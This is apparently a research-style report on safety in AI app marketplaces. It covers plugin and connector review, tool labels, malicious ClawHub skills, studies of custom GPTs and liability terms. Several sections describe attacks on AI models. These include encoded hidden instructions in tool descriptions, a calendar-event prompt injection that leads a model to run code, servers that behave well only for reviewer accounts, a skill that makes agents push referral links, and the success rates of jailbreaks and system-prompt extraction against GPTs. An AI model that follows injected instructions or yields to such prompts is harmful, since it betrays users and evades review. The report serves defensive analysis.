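This works best against exact copies, which are a small part of the problem. Zhu and colleagues found that only 3% of pairs of skills with the same name were identical, and a rival can ask any chatbot to reword a page of instructions. The builder may also struggle to prove copying, because they can see how a suspected clone behaves but not necessarily its instructions or server code. A dishonest rival could also send a notice against the original, since OpenAI's terms let the company remove material that someone merely alleges is infringing. The builder could appeal, but might lose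 users in the meantime.

Trademark claims cover names and logos. Imitative names were the bigger source of policy violations in Xie and colleagues' samples, so these claims may do more for safety than copyright notices. They require a distinctive name, however, and "Prompt Engineer" would be hard to claim. OpenAI already tells builders to avoid generic names, which should make impostors easier to spot. But a hobbyist with a free app is unlikely to register a trademark or hire a lawyer to defend it.

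OpenAI also requires everyone who submits a plugin to verify their identity. Someone banned for cloning then needs another identity to return, and a harmed user has a better chance of finding someone to hold responsible. Verification doesn't show who wrote an app first or whether anyone tested it.

The platform can find clones more easily than builders can, because it can compare all the listings and any skill files builders submit. It would need to look beyond exact matches, which accounted for only about a quarter of the redundancy Zhu and colleagues found. Xie and colleagues recommend checking for plagiarism at submission and ranking original apps above clones. Such a ranking would reward builders for being first, but a later version with better safeguards may deserve the top spot.

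Requiring the same security check of every app that can do serious harm would be more useful for safety. In the earlier example, the rival could charge $4 only because it saved $1,000 on the check. If the platform makes both builders pay for the check, the rival can still copy the instructions, but it can no longer undercut the original by saving on security.

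## How platforms review apps and what they forbid

OpenAI and Anthropic both check submissions and ban some kinds of app. OpenAI's review team looks at a plugin before it enters the directory. By default, Anthropic lists connectors after an automatic scan and later looks more closely at only some of them. Neither company names an outside security audit among its requirements for an app.

### A plugin's route into ChatGPT

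Take Cedar, the email app in the earlier example whose builder paid for a security check. According to OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*, Cedar would reach the directory like this:

1. The builder verifies their identity as an individual or a business. OpenAI rejects plugins published under an unverified name.
2. The builder uploads a ZIP file with the listing text, any skills and the address of the MCP server. Automated checks look for problems in the text and the skills.
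3. The builder puts a code from OpenAI on the server's web domain, which proves that they control it. OpenAI then connects to the server and scans its tools.
4. The builder provides a test account with sample data, a video of the plugin working, and eight test cases. In five of them the plugin should do its job, and in three it should not act. OpenAI's sample cases for a note-taking plugin include refusing to transfer $100 and refusing to delete all the user's notes.
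5. The review team tests the plugin and emails its feedback. A builder can appeal a rejection by replying to the email.
6. Once OpenAI approves the plugin, the builder decides when to publish it.

The builder has to fix setup errors before step 5, but can leave other automated findings for the review team to consider.

OpenAI scans a published plugin's server every day. Changes to tools go live if they pass the automated checks. If they fail, a new tool stays unavailable and an existing tool keeps its approved description. The builder can appeal, but automatic updates stop in the meantime. Changing a skill or the listing text requires a new ZIP file, and changing the server's address requires help from support. OpenAI can remove an approved plugin if it later finds a violation.

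### Verified and Community connectors

Anthropic asks builders for less at the start. A builder with a paid Claude plan enters the server's address in the developer portal, which reads the server's tools and flags missing labels. The builder then describes what data the connector handles, confirms that they have run every tool, and accepts seven policy statements. Anthropic scans the submission and by default lists it as a Community connector. Reviewers ask for a test account only if the connector moves on to Verified review.

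| Label | What Anthropic has done | What users see |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | Tested the tools for quality and compatibility, and checked the connector against its policy | A checkmark |
| Community | Screened the connector, but not in depth | A "Community" label, and a reminder before they connect |
| Custom | Nothing, because the user added the connector by its address | No directory listing |

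Anthropic warns that verification of a connector "isn't a security audit" and that the builder can change the tools afterwards. Anthropic's functional tests mostly show that the connector works. If a reviewer asks an email connector for yesterday's messages and gets them, the reviewer has learned little about where else the server sends those messages.

The label also has little effect on what a connector can do. Only Verified connectors can show embedded websites inside Claude, but once a user connects a Community connector, its tools have the same access as any other connector's.

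Builders can't apply for the Verified label. An automated process flags connectors that are highly useful to Claude users, and Anthropic may then review those. This is a sensible way to use scarce reviewers, since a fault in a popular connector can hurt more people. But it means Cedar's builder can't earn the label with a $1,000 security check, and the label comes too late to help a careful newcomer find its first users.

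Anthropic also reviews connectors after listing them and can require builders to fix problems. A reviewer must approve any edits to a listing. Builders get a dashboard with error rates for the busiest tools, which helps honest ones notice faults. According to Anthropic, the dashboard also shows each connector's rank by the number of Claude accounts that contacted it in the past 30 days. Splitting one job into several calls therefore wouldn't raise that rank.

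### What the rules protect against

Several rules limit the data builders can collect. OpenAI tells them to ask only for what a task needs, and never for the full conversation. For example, a restaurant plugin should use the rough location that ChatGPT supplies instead of asking for an address. Anthropic's *Software Directory Policy* bans collecting extra conversation data, even for logging, and bans extracting Claude's memory, chat history or the user's files.

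These limits protect users even when a builder has poor security, because a server can't leak a conversation it never received.

OpenAI bans plugins from handling payment card data, protected health information, government ID numbers, and passwords or other credentials. It allows other legally sensitive data only if the plugin strictly needs it, the user has consented, and the builder has prominently disclosed the collection. Anthropic asks builders whether their connector handles personal health data, but its list of unsupported uses doesn't include health.

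Every ChatGPT plugin must suit users aged 13 to 17, and none may target younger children. OpenAI says it will support adult plugins once it has suitable age checks and controls.

OpenAI also bans plugins that transfer money or cryptocurrency, or that carry out investment trades. Yet its help page for the Coinbase plugin discusses completed trades and submitted orders, so OpenAI either makes exceptions or applies the ban more narrowly than its wording suggests. Anthropic openly allows exceptions to its own ban.

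The last group of rules covers hidden instructions. A tool's description could include an instruction for the model to send the user's files to a stranger, perhaps encoded so that a human reviewer would overlook it. OpenAI bans descriptions that contain instructions to obtain secrets, make unauthorised transfers or override ChatGPT's safeguards, whether or not the instructions are encoded. Anthropic bans all encoded instructions. It also bans descriptions that direct Claude to fetch instructions from elsewhere, since a builder could change those after the review.

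Both companies also restrict tools that are too broad. Anthropic rejects any tool that both reads and changes data, and OpenAI bans general-purpose tools that perform operations the builder hasn't listed separately for review. Without these rules, a builder could get approval for one vague tool and use it for things the reviewers never saw.

### The three tool labels

Tool labels help an AI product decide when to ask the user for permission. Each label is either true or false:

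| Label | Example of "true" | Example of "false" |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Looking up the status of an order | Sending an email |
| Destructive | Deleting a file | Adding a new note |
| Open-world | Searching the public web | Searching one company's private workspace |

A read-only tool can still be risky. A web search changes nothing, but it can return a page with malicious instructions for the model, which is why the open-world label is separate. OpenAI also tells builders that an action can be destructive even if it can be undone.

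OpenAI requires all three labels. Anthropic requires each tool to have a title and whichever of the first two labels applies. If a builder leaves the labels out, AI products are supposed to treat the tool as able to change things, destroy things and reach the outside world.

The labels have become more important as apps do more. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites Stein's analysis of 177,436 MCP tools, in which tools that change things rose from 27% to 65% of tool use between November 2024 and February 2026.

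Builders have a reason to mislabel their tools. Claude can run a read-only tool without asking each time, but always asks before it runs a destructive one. If a builder falsely labels a deletion tool as read-only, the app interrupts users less, but they lose the chance to stop a mistaken deletion.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Plugins* documentation called wrong or missing labels a common cause of rejection, and builders had to justify each label in writing. OpenAI has since dropped that requirement, and builders can now appeal when its automated review flags a label. This saves honest builders some work, but it makes the accuracy of the automated review more important.

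A label doesn't restrict what a tool can do. The Model Context Protocol project (2026) warns that a server labelled read-only can still delete the user's files. The label also helps only if the AI product acts on it. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 41 open-source programs and toolkits that connect models to MCP servers. In nearly all of them, labelling a tool as destructive didn't affect whether the program asked the user before running it.

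Yao and colleagues estimate that most of this gap would close if programs asked users to approve every tool not labeled as safe. But users would then also have to approve most of the harmless tools that look risky, and people who see that many requests may stop reading them.

### A registry with little screening

The official MCP Registry is a useful comparison because almost anyone can publish there. The Model Context Protocol project launched it as a public catalogue from which other companies could build their own marketplaces, and left most of the screening to those companies (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The registry's maintainers tell users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". They remove illegal content, malware, spam and servers that don't work, but they keep servers that have security flaws.

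Labelling in the MCP Registry is patchy. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) examined 195 working servers and found no labels on 58.8% of their 2,766 tools. Builders in that sample labelled either all of a server's tools or none, so a few servers with hundreds of tools can change that percentage a lot. In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) examined 98,291 tools on the registry's remote servers. They found that labels were widely used, but concluded that they give only coarse hints about what a call will do.

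In an earlier, hand-picked set of servers, only 41.5% of tools lacked labels. But the set contained many model servers whose makers label their tools anyway, so this figure isn't evidence that screening makes builders more careful.

An open registry lets a hobbyist publish a useful server without waiting for anyone's approval, and no company can keep the server out for competing with its own product. But the registry gives the hobbyist almost no reason to spend money on safety.

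### What review does to safety spending

Review influences builders mostly through the threat of rejection. If an app would earn $2,000 a year and a careless flaw adds 10 percentage points to its chance of rejection, fixing the flaw is worth $200 to the builder. If reviewers can't detect the flaw, fixing it doesn't improve the app's chance of approval.

A fixed standard stops rivals from saving money by skipping the basics, since Alder, Birch and Cedar all have to limit the data they collect, label their tools and prepare eight test cases. But Cedar's builder gets no credit from OpenAI for the extra security check, because Cedar would pass the review without it. Review could even slightly reduce demand for safety if users assume that every listed app is safe and stop looking for a safer one.

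OpenAI had some penalties short of removal in the GPT Store. OpenAI's *DSA Transparency Report* for 2024 explains that the company could keep a GPT off the store's home page, remove it from the store, or make it private. Home-page placement could in principle reward builders who do more than the minimum, if safety is one of the selection criteria.

Platforms could also raise the minimum, but requiring the $1,000 check for every app would drive out those that earn little. Matching the standard to the damage an app can do would be better. A unit converter might need only a scan, while an app that can delete files would need the full check. OpenAI already does something like this with plugins that embed web pages, which may face additional review. But if platforms used the tool labels to sort apps, a builder could avoid both the $1,000 check and the confirmation prompts by mislabelling a tool,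 so reviewers would have to test whether the labels are accurate.

### Where banned apps go

Enforcing a ban costs a platform less than auditing apps, and bans prevent some harm. But they also exclude useful apps. Someone who struggles with a bank's website might benefit a lot from being able to ask ChatGPT to pay the rent, and a patient might want a plugin that explains their test results.

Claude users can still add a connector that is banned from the directory, without any review. OpenAI doesn't accept plugins with lifecycle hooks (commands that run automatically at set points in an agent's work), but it tells builders that users can install them by hand in the desktop version of Codex.

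Suppose a platform bans apps that transfer money, but people can still find an unreviewed one that is ten times as likely to lose their money as a reviewed app would be. The ban then reduces total losses only if fewer than one in ten people who want to transfer money use the unreviewed app. Most people probably won't bother to find an unlisted server, so the ban may well reduce losses. It wouldn't if a popular banned app gave its users simple instructions for adding it themselves.

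Exceptions tend to help large companies. Anthropic, for example, allows rare exceptions to its directory terms for strategic partners. A hobbyist applying through the submission form doesn't have the lawyers or the contact at Anthropic that a bank has.

### Waiting times and missing figures

Slow reviews also favour large companies. In the forum thread *ChatGPT App Review Pending for 6+ Weeks, Is This Normal?*, one builder had been waiting since 11 June 2026, and another reported waiting almost two months. OpenAI's support staff replied that waits had grown because more people were submitting apps, but gave no timetable.

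In *App rejected after a month with no explanation*, _millie.on described finding the word "Rejected" on the dashboard and never getting an email. Support staff had no access to the reviewers' notes. They advised the builder to fix the app and resubmit it, but could not say what to fix.

A builder who spends $3,000 a month on wages and servers loses $6,000 in a two-month wait, which is six times the price of the security check. A large company can put its staff on other work and sell other products while it waits.

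Review delays can also make apps less safe. In _millie.on's thread, the software company Mergado said that users of its newly published plugin were getting an outdated, malfunctioning version while the latest one waited for review. OpenAI's daily scans should now get many such fixes out faster, but a fix to a skill still needs a new package and its own checks.

These threads, like the forum complaints about ranking, probably exaggerate the problem. They can't be checked against official figures, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes review times, rejection rates or removal totals for its current directory. Anthropic says only that review times depend on the queue.

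OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives totals for government data requests and child-safety reports in the first half of 2026, but none for plugin reviews. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists GPTs, but not apps or plugins, among the services covered by its EU moderation data. OpenAI had opened app submissions to everyone only two weeks before the end of 2025. The EU has since designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. The law firm Pinsent Masons says this brings wider transparency duties, but it's unclear whether those duties extend to plugins.

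A breakdown of rejections by reason would be more useful for judging a review process than a rejection rate alone, since a low rate could mean lenient reviewers or well-prepared builders. It would also show builders what to fix before submitting, for example if reviewers rejected a third of email plugins for collecting too much data.

### What review can miss

An AI app may behave badly only in certain conversations. Suppose a medical plugin gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 200. A reviewer who tries eight typical conversations has about a 4% chance of seeing it, and would need about 600 for a 95% chance. A person can't hold 600 conversations with every app, but a platform could have another model do so, ideally with questions that the builder didn't write.

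OpenAI's reviewers sign in with an account that the builder created for them, so a dishonest builder can program the server to behave well for that account and differently for everyone else. More testing from that account won't reveal the difference, but reviewers could also test from ordinary accounts that the builder can't recognise.

Reviewers also look at one app at a time, whereas some dangers come from combining apps. The Model Context Protocol project describes an attack in which someone plants instructions in a Google Calendar event. The user's calendar app passes the event to the model, which follows the instructions and uses another tool that can run code. The calendar app and the code tool could each pass review. To prevent the attack, the AI product has to track what the model has read and ask for approval before the model takes a risky step.

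An app may change after approval. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) tracked an MCP registry for 89 days and found that a platform would miss some outdated descriptions if it rechecked servers based on how often they had changed before. OpenAI avoids this problem by scanning every hosted server daily. It also keeps the old description in place until a new one passes, so a builder can't simply add hidden instructions to a tool's description after approval.

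But OpenAI cannot see most of a server's code. Birch's builder could start copying users' emails to a data broker without changing the names, descriptions or labels of Birch's tools, and the daily scan would not flag it.

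## Harmful and insecure apps found in AI marketplaces

Researchers have scanned or tested hundreds of thousands of AI apps. Some found that fewer than 1% were harmful and others that over 95% were insecure, mostly because they measured different things. A malicious app is built to hurt someone, while an insecure app may come from a well-meaning builder but other people can misuse it or break into it. Ranking safe apps higher might persuade a careless builder to make an app more secure, but it won't persuade a malicious one.

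### What builders make and what people use

Su, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *GPT Store Mining and Analysis*, counted the GPTs in each of the store's categories that March. Lifestyle and education had the most, with about 3,550 each, followed by productivity with 2,978. Image generation was the smallest of the seven named categories, with 1,091. But among the 500 busiest GPTs in one week that month, image generators were used the most, averaging about 128,000 conversations each, compared with about 21,000 for education GPTs.

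Most GPTs had few users. Of the roughly 6,200 medical GPTs in *Do No Harm?* (2026), 86% had fewer than 100 conversations and 91% had no ratings, so people looking for medical advice usually had no feedback from earlier users to guide them. OpenAI's listings probably concentrated use further. *A First Look at GPT Apps* (2024) reports that the store showed the top 16 apps in each category, all with over 100,000 conversations, and that this exposure brought them more users.

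Downloads on ClawHub, the OpenClaw skill registry, are also concentrated in a small share of skills. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, collected its 65,175 listings in June 2026 and found that the top 1% had 21% of all downloads and the top 10% had 47%. Reviewing the top 650 skills in depth would therefore cover about a fifth of downloads, if the download counts are accurate. The median skill had 515 downloads, yet 78% of skills had neither a star nor a comment. Some of those downloads probably came from automated tools.

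Xiong and Zhang searched the text of these skills for signs of risky abilities and found mentions of running system commands in 58% and of network access in 57%. A text search doesn't show what a skill does when it runs, and many useful skills need both abilities.

### GPTs that broke OpenAI's rules

In May 2024, Su and colleagues published tests of 1,000 GPTs. They checked the GPTs manually and found eight that offered services against OpenAI's policies. Two were virtual girlfriends, two involved gambling, and the other four involved copyright, academic fraud, a political topic and vulgar content. The researchers found no GPT that sent users to malicious websites.

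They also suspected two cases of ranking manipulation. A calculator GPT went from no conversations to 25,000 in one day but gained fewer than 50 reviews. That looks like automated traffic, though a link from a popular website could also explain it.

Eight in 1,000 is 0.8%, but that isn't an estimate for the whole store. Su and colleagues chose GPTs that could analyse data, run code or handle files because they expected those to be riskier.

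Shen, Shen and colleagues (2025) covered far more of the store in *GPTracker*, collecting 755,297 GPTs over eight months. They had a language model score the GPTs for misuse, added human review, and identified 2,051 misused GPTs, or 0.27%. They recorded only 28,464 conversations, so they can't have talked to most of the GPTs and probably missed some that looked harmless from the outside.

Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) tested 782 GPTs in conversation to see whether they followed OpenAI's policies. *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues, 2025) reports that over half of them broke the rules. The tests concentrated on romantic, cybersecurity and academic GPTs, where violations are likely, so the figure doesn't describe the store as a whole. Still, few GPTs openly advertise something forbidden, but many more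 will provide it when asked.

### How easily GPTs give in to misuse

Ogundoyin and colleagues started with a random 5% of a catalogue of 349,000 GPTs, of which 14,904 were still available. They sent the GPTs a set of prepared prompts, one for each of seven kinds of misuse, and recorded whether each GPT gave in:

| What the tester tried to get | Share of GPTs that gave in |
|---|---|
| Dangerous instructions, through role-play | 96.5% |
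| The GPT's own hidden instructions | 92.9% |
| A phishing email | 91.2% |
| A message that tricks someone into revealing a login | 80.1% |
| Malicious code | 69.5% |
| Sources of pirated software | 51.4% |
| A persona that ignores all rules | 6.0% |

Only 20 GPTs in the store's named categories, or 0.47%, resisted all seven.

The sample is smaller than it first appears, and the counts by category add up to only about 4,650 GPTs, partly because the researchers tested just 200 from each of the two catch-all categories. They also used only one prompt per kind of misuse, so the results depend heavily on the wording. A different role-play or persona might have worked on far fewer GPTs or far more.

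The failures also harm different people. A GPT that reveals its instructions mainly harms its builder, who may soon face a clone, whereas a user who has a GPT write a phishing email harms the recipient. Users therefore have no reason to prefer a GPT that refuses, and a builder who pays to prevent this misuse shouldn't expect to gain customers.

Failure rates varied by category, often in line with the GPTs' purpose. About 88% of programming GPTs wrote malicious code, compared with 39% of image generators. Productivity GPTs had the highest rate of writing phishing messages to steal logins, at 94%, versus 55% for programming GPTs. A builder who tells a GPT to be as helpful as possible with code may not have considered what code it shouldn't write.

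Popularity made less difference. Ogundoyin and colleagues ranked GPTs by conversations, ratings and reviews, then compared the top 35%, the middle 30% and the bottom 35%. The less popular GPTs generally did somewhat worse, but over 90% of GPTs in each group wrote the phishing email.

### How much comes from the underlying model

A GPT can be insecure because of its builder's instructions or because of OpenAI's model. Ogundoyin and colleagues gave eight of OpenAI's standard models the same prompts they had given the GPTs. Each failed between one and three of the seven tests, and none wrote the phishing email, whereas 91% of the GPTs did. The researchers conclude that customising a model tends to weaken its safeguards.

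One result doesn't fit this pattern, however, because the standard GPT-4 adopted the persona that ignores all rules, while 94% of the GPTs refused to. The GPTs may have run on a different version of the model, or the answers may vary between attempts. In either case, some of the gap between GPTs and standard models may have nothing to do with builders. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite, that most violations came from the base model and not from customisation.

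Ogundoyin and colleagues also asked the GPTs which model they ran on. Of those that answered, both the GPTs that had resisted every attack and those that had resisted none named GPT-4 or a faster version of it. If these answers are accurate, they suggest that builders' instructions made the difference, but models are often wrong about their own version.

All of these tests are now mostly of historical interest, because OpenAI has replaced the models behind GPTs several times since.

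### Character bots and children

The platform's model has even more influence over character bots. *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms* (Wei, Zhang and Tyson, 2025) tested characters on 16 popular platforms with 5,000 questions covering 16 kinds of risk. On average, 65.1% of the replies were unsafe, compared with 17.7% for the baseline models.

Safety also varied a lot between characters and correlated with features such as personality, so the persona seems to matter as well as the platform. These results come from benchmark questions, though, and people who chat with a character about their day will get a much smaller share of unsafe replies.

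In 2025, two American advocacy groups, ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative, tested what children might encounter on Character.AI. Adult researchers used accounts registered to children and spent 50 hours talking to 50 bots. They logged 669 harmful interactions, about one every five minutes. Of these, 296 involved grooming or sexual exploitation, the largest category, and 173 involved emotional manipulation.

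These numbers are alarming, but they don't show how often real children have such conversations. The groups campaign for stricter rules, they picked the bots, and an adult looking for problems may steer a conversation differently from a 13-year-old. The study does show that the bots behaved this way even when the account was registered to a child. That failure belongs mostly to the platform, because it knew the age on the account, while a builder who writes a persona has no control over who talks to it.

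In October 2025, Character.AI went much further than filtering individual characters and announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by late November. This protects children from harmful personas if the company can tell which users are children, but it also blocks their access to harmless ones.

### Malicious skills on ClawHub

The clearest case of deliberate harm in an AI app marketplace began in early 2026. The security company Koi audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of which appeared to come from a single campaign (*ClawHavoc*, 2026). They were disguised as useful tools, such as cryptocurrency trackers and video summarisers, and got people to install software that stole passwords and other data. By 16 February, the registry had grown to over 10,700 skills, and Koi had counted 824 malicious ones.

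Publishing a skill was almost free and, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), required only a text file and an account more than a week old. Another security firm linked at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. It reached this higher total by 5 February, before Koi reached 824, so the two firms must have counted differently. A $10 fee per skill would have cost the attackers almost $12,000, but it would also have deterred many honest hobbyists.

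The attackers also inflated download counts and ratings, so their skills appeared above legitimate ones. The fake downloads make it hard to tell how many people installed the skills, and none of these studies measured how many computers were infected.

In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a much lower share of malicious skills in two other community registries. They collected 98,380 skills in January and found suspicious patterns in 4,287. They ran those in isolated test environments with fake passwords as bait, then manually reviewed the 762 that misbehaved. They confirmed 157 as malicious, and the registries removed all of them.

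This method produces few false accusations, but it misses any malicious skill that doesn't match a known pattern or doesn't misbehave during a short test. Registries can't just block everything that looks suspicious, because for each skill that Liu and colleagues confirmed as malicious, their first search flagged 26 others.

*MalSkills* (2026) covers about 150,000 skills from seven registries. An automated tool flagged 620, and the researchers manually confirmed that 400 were malicious. In three registries that advertise security checks, including ClawHub, they found 262 malicious skills that nobody had reported before.

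In *ClawHub Security Signals*, Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026) published ClawHub's own verdicts on 67,453 skills as of 31 May. They work for NVIDIA and the OpenClaw Foundation, so they were partly assessing their own system. The verdicts come almost entirely from a language model, and the researchers warn against using them to estimate how common malicious skills are.

| Count | Skills covered | Malicious | Share |
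|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, early February 2026 | 2,857 on ClawHub | 341 | 11.9% |
| Koi, 16 February | Over 10,700 on ClawHub | 824 | About 7.7% |
| Liu and colleagues, January | 98,380 in two other registries | 157 | 0.16% |
| *MalSkills*, March | About 150,000 in seven registries | 400 | About 0.27% |
| Koc and colleagues, 31 May | 67,453 on ClawHub | 206 | 0.3% |

One campaign explains most of the gap between these shares. Without its 335 skills, Koi's first audit would have found six malicious skills among 2,522, or 0.24%, which is close to the other estimates. Six is a small number to rely on, but other findings also suggest that a few campaigns produce many of the malicious skills. One attacker accounted for 54% of the malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed. In *MalSkillBench* (2026), 86% of 703 malicious skills from ClawHub used the same trick of requiring the user to install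 something else first. So perhaps one skill in several hundred is malicious in ordinary times, and a few active attackers can push the share far higher within weeks.

Carelessness is much more common. ClawHub labelled 37.8% of skills "suspicious" at the end of May, which mostly means that someone should review them before trusting them. Typical reasons were unclear disclosure or more access than the task needed. One, a TV remote control, came from a known OpenClaw maintainer. It was genuine, but it included poorly disclosed ways to send it commands, without clear limits on who could use them.

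### What ClawHub changed

After the first reports in February, ClawHub began checking skills with VirusTotal, a service that combines the results of many antivirus programs. It also added its own automated reviewer, ClawScan, and blocked downloads of skills it judged malicious. On 1 June it announced a partnership with NVIDIA, whose scanner checks for risky instructions and excessive permissions as well as harmful code.

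Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, still found five harmful skills that ClawHub hadn't blocked between February and May. Two delivered the same kind of password-stealing software as the February campaign. After Unit 42 reported the five skills, ClawHub deleted them and banned the accounts. This count can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because Unit 42 was looking for bad examples and doesn't say how many skills it checked.

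The scanners rarely flag the same skills. Koc and colleagues found that 82% of flagged skills were flagged by only one scanner. These differences are partly useful, since antivirus programs look for known malware and NVIDIA's tool looks for risky instructions, but they leave it unclear which warnings to believe.

Xiong and Zhang compared the scanners' results with human judgments. Two annotators judged 180 skills without seeing those results, then settled their disagreements. ClawHub's language-model scanner caught 61% of the skills that the annotators thought needed review. VirusTotal caught 25%, and a scanner that searches for suspicious code patterns caught 22%. The annotators also thought that 24% of the skills that no scanner flagged needed review.

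Needing review is a much weaker finding than being malicious. The 180 skills also came from only 276 that the researchers could match exactly to an archive from March, so the results may not hold for the whole registry. Still, a clean result from one scanner doesn't prove that a skill is safe or that its builder was careful.

ClawHub also became harder for outsiders to study. During Xiong and Zhang's research, the public archive of its skill files became inaccessible, and user comments disappeared from the listing pages. There may have been good reasons for these changes, such as to avoid distributing malware. But people outside the company found the February campaign because they could download and inspect every skill.

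### Insecure MCP servers

Researchers studying MCP servers have mostly looked for security flaws rather than dishonest builders. In *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance*, Hasan and colleagues (2025) scanned 1,899 open-source servers and found ordinary software vulnerabilities in 7.2% of them. The true share could be higher or lower because automated scanners miss flaws and raise false alarms.

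Public records still list few MCP flaws. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) started with 119 entries in the main public database of software flaws and confirmed that 24 concerned MCP, as of February. Most of the 24 were critical or high severity. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) combined database entries with reports from 100 GitHub projects and counted 53 vulnerabilities in 45 servers. Flaws appear in a database only after somebody examines the server, so a short list doesn't mean the software is safe. People also report severe flaws more readily than trivial ones, so the typical flaw is probably less serious than the typical database entry.

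*Exposed by Design* (2026) reports on four internet searches for active MCP servers in July 2026. The researchers confirmed about 640 servers and tested 414, a small part of the more than 21,000 MCP-related addresses that an internet scanning company had estimated in May. The number of confirmed servers fell by 41.6% in the 72 hours between the third and fourth searches. The paper takes this as a sign that builders treat their servers as temporary and that nothing consistently requires a security check before servers go online.

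If that is right, it helps explain the flaws, because a builder has little reason to spend $1,000 on a security check for a server they plan to shut down within days. But many of these servers were probably experiments that no marketplace ever listed, so their flaws are weak evidence about the servers behind reviewed plugins and connectors.

### Do pay and ranking cause the harm?

We would expect high failure rates if marketplaces don't reward safety, but we would also see them if builders were careless, reviewers let too much through, or the underlying model was easy to fool. Comparing groups of apps can help distinguish these explanations.

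The comparison with the most data is between popular and obscure apps. Ogundoyin and colleagues found that popular GPTs did only slightly better, and Rodriguez and colleagues found no link between popularity and following OpenAI's rules. The most popular apps should be less safe than the rest if ranking by usage strongly favoured unsafe apps, or clearly safer if users managed to reward safety, and neither study found such a difference.

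This fits the idea that users can't see safety and so can't reward it, but the GPTs' shared model could also explain it. When over 90% of GPTs fail a test because the model they share fails it, popular and obscure GPTs will get similar results however the ranking works. The harder tests are a little more informative. Most of the GPTs that resisted all seven kinds of misuse weren't among the top-ranked in their categories, but there were only about 20 of them, so that could easily be chance.

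The share of malicious skills on ClawHub fell from 11.9% in early February to 0.3% at the end of May, after ClawHub introduced automatic screening. The screening very likely helped, because blocking a malicious skill stops people from downloading it. Some of the drop may have other causes, since Koi and ClawHub judged skills differently, ClawHub had removed the skills from the first campaign, and tens of thousands of new skills had diluted any malicious ones that remained. If the background rate was already about 0.24%, screening may have done much more to stop one campaign than to change how ordinary builders behave.

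ClawHub changed its screening and not how authors earn money, so the change also can't show how pay affects safety. It does make weak screening a more convincing explanation for the February campaign than bad incentives for builders. The attackers were going to steal passwords anyway, and they went where publishing was easy.

Ranking helped the attackers, who faked popularity to get their skills in front of more people. But they already wanted to spread those skills, and nobody has shown that ranking made an honest builder dishonest.

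No study has properly compared marketplaces that pay builders with those that don't. OpenAI's small pilot of payments for GPT builders could have provided some evidence, but OpenAI chose who took part and hasn't published any safety results. Comparing Poe, where builders can charge per message, with the GPT Store wouldn't isolate the effect of payment either, because the two also differ in their models, users and rules.

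One skill that Unit 42 found shows that builders can profit from misleading users even if the platform pays them nothing. The skill offered advice on banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges. It included instructions for the agent to use the author's referral links for about 60 products, and the author could change the list after people had installed the skill. Paying authors wouldn't necessarily have prevented this, since the author could have collected referral income as well as the platform's payments.

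If customised GPTs are easier to misuse than standard models, then builders' choices matter, and a builder could make a GPT safer at little cost by writing clearer instructions. Leaving out such protections would then suggest ignorance more than a deliberate decision to save money. But Ogundoyin and colleagues didn't ask builders why they had left them out, and someone who expects no reward for safety also has little reason to learn about it.

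A platform could test the causes by experiment. It could give security-checked apps the top places in some randomly chosen categories, and see whether more builders pay for checks and whether serious flaws become rarer than in the other categories. It could also test engagement pay by paying a random group of builders for engagement and comparing their apps with other builders' apps. OpenAI has already experimented with how ChatGPT suggests apps, so it would mainly need to measure safety as well as usage.

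## Who is liable when an app causes harm

Contracts put most of the cost of a harmful app on its builder, who is often the party least able to pay. Courts can move some of that cost to the platform, but US courts have barely begun to rule on AI products, and the EU's new product liability rules do not apply until 9 December 2026.

### What builders and users agree to

OpenAI's developer terms make builders solely responsible for their apps and require them to indemnify OpenAI, which means covering its losses and legal fees if a third party brings a claim related to the app. The wording isn't limited to claims caused by the builder's own mistakes. If OpenAI's model garbled correct information from a builder's server and someone got hurt, OpenAI could argue that the builder must reimburse it for the damages.

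The terms also cap OpenAI's liability to the builder at $100, for example if OpenAI wrongly removes an app. The cap doesn't limit what an injured third party can recover from OpenAI. The terms don't cap the builder's own liability.

Anthropic's directory terms require a similar indemnity, which extends to users' interactions with the builder's software. Builders must also give people a way to report security flaws and must investigate those reports with reasonable care, which probably improves safety more than the indemnity does.

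Other contracts are slightly more favorable to builders. Microsoft's *AI Plugin Agreement* requires the builder to defend Microsoft only against claims arising from the builder's breaches of the agreement, and it caps Microsoft's liability to the builder at $5,000. OpenAI's *Merchant Feed Terms of Service* cap OpenAI's liability at $1,000.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, also make users responsible for what they do through third-party apps, which they use at their own risk, and for what their dots do, including purchases. OpenAI tells users to enable an app only if they trust the service behind it and have read its terms and privacy policy, but someone who connects eleven plugins in an evening has almost certainly not read them all.

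The same terms describe third-party apps as "not developed or verified by OpenAI", even though OpenAI's reviewers test plugins before listing them. OpenAI has a legal reason to play down its review, because an injured user could otherwise argue that they relied on it.

### Why a poor builder's indemnity protects no one

Suppose the app in the earlier example leaks its customers' files, and the victims win $1 million from OpenAI. The indemnity entitles OpenAI to recover all of it from the builder. But the builder has only $20,000, so OpenAI would still lose $980,000, and the legal fees for collecting the $20,000 could easily equal that amount.

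The indemnity doesn't help the victims either, since the builder's promise is to OpenAI. It also gives the builder no new reason to buy the $1,000 security check, because the builder could already lose everything in a lawsuit.

Liability does affect companies with money. Booking.com could pay damages, so it has to worry about claims over errors it can't prevent, including the model's. This may be another reason for large partners to limit what their apps can do.

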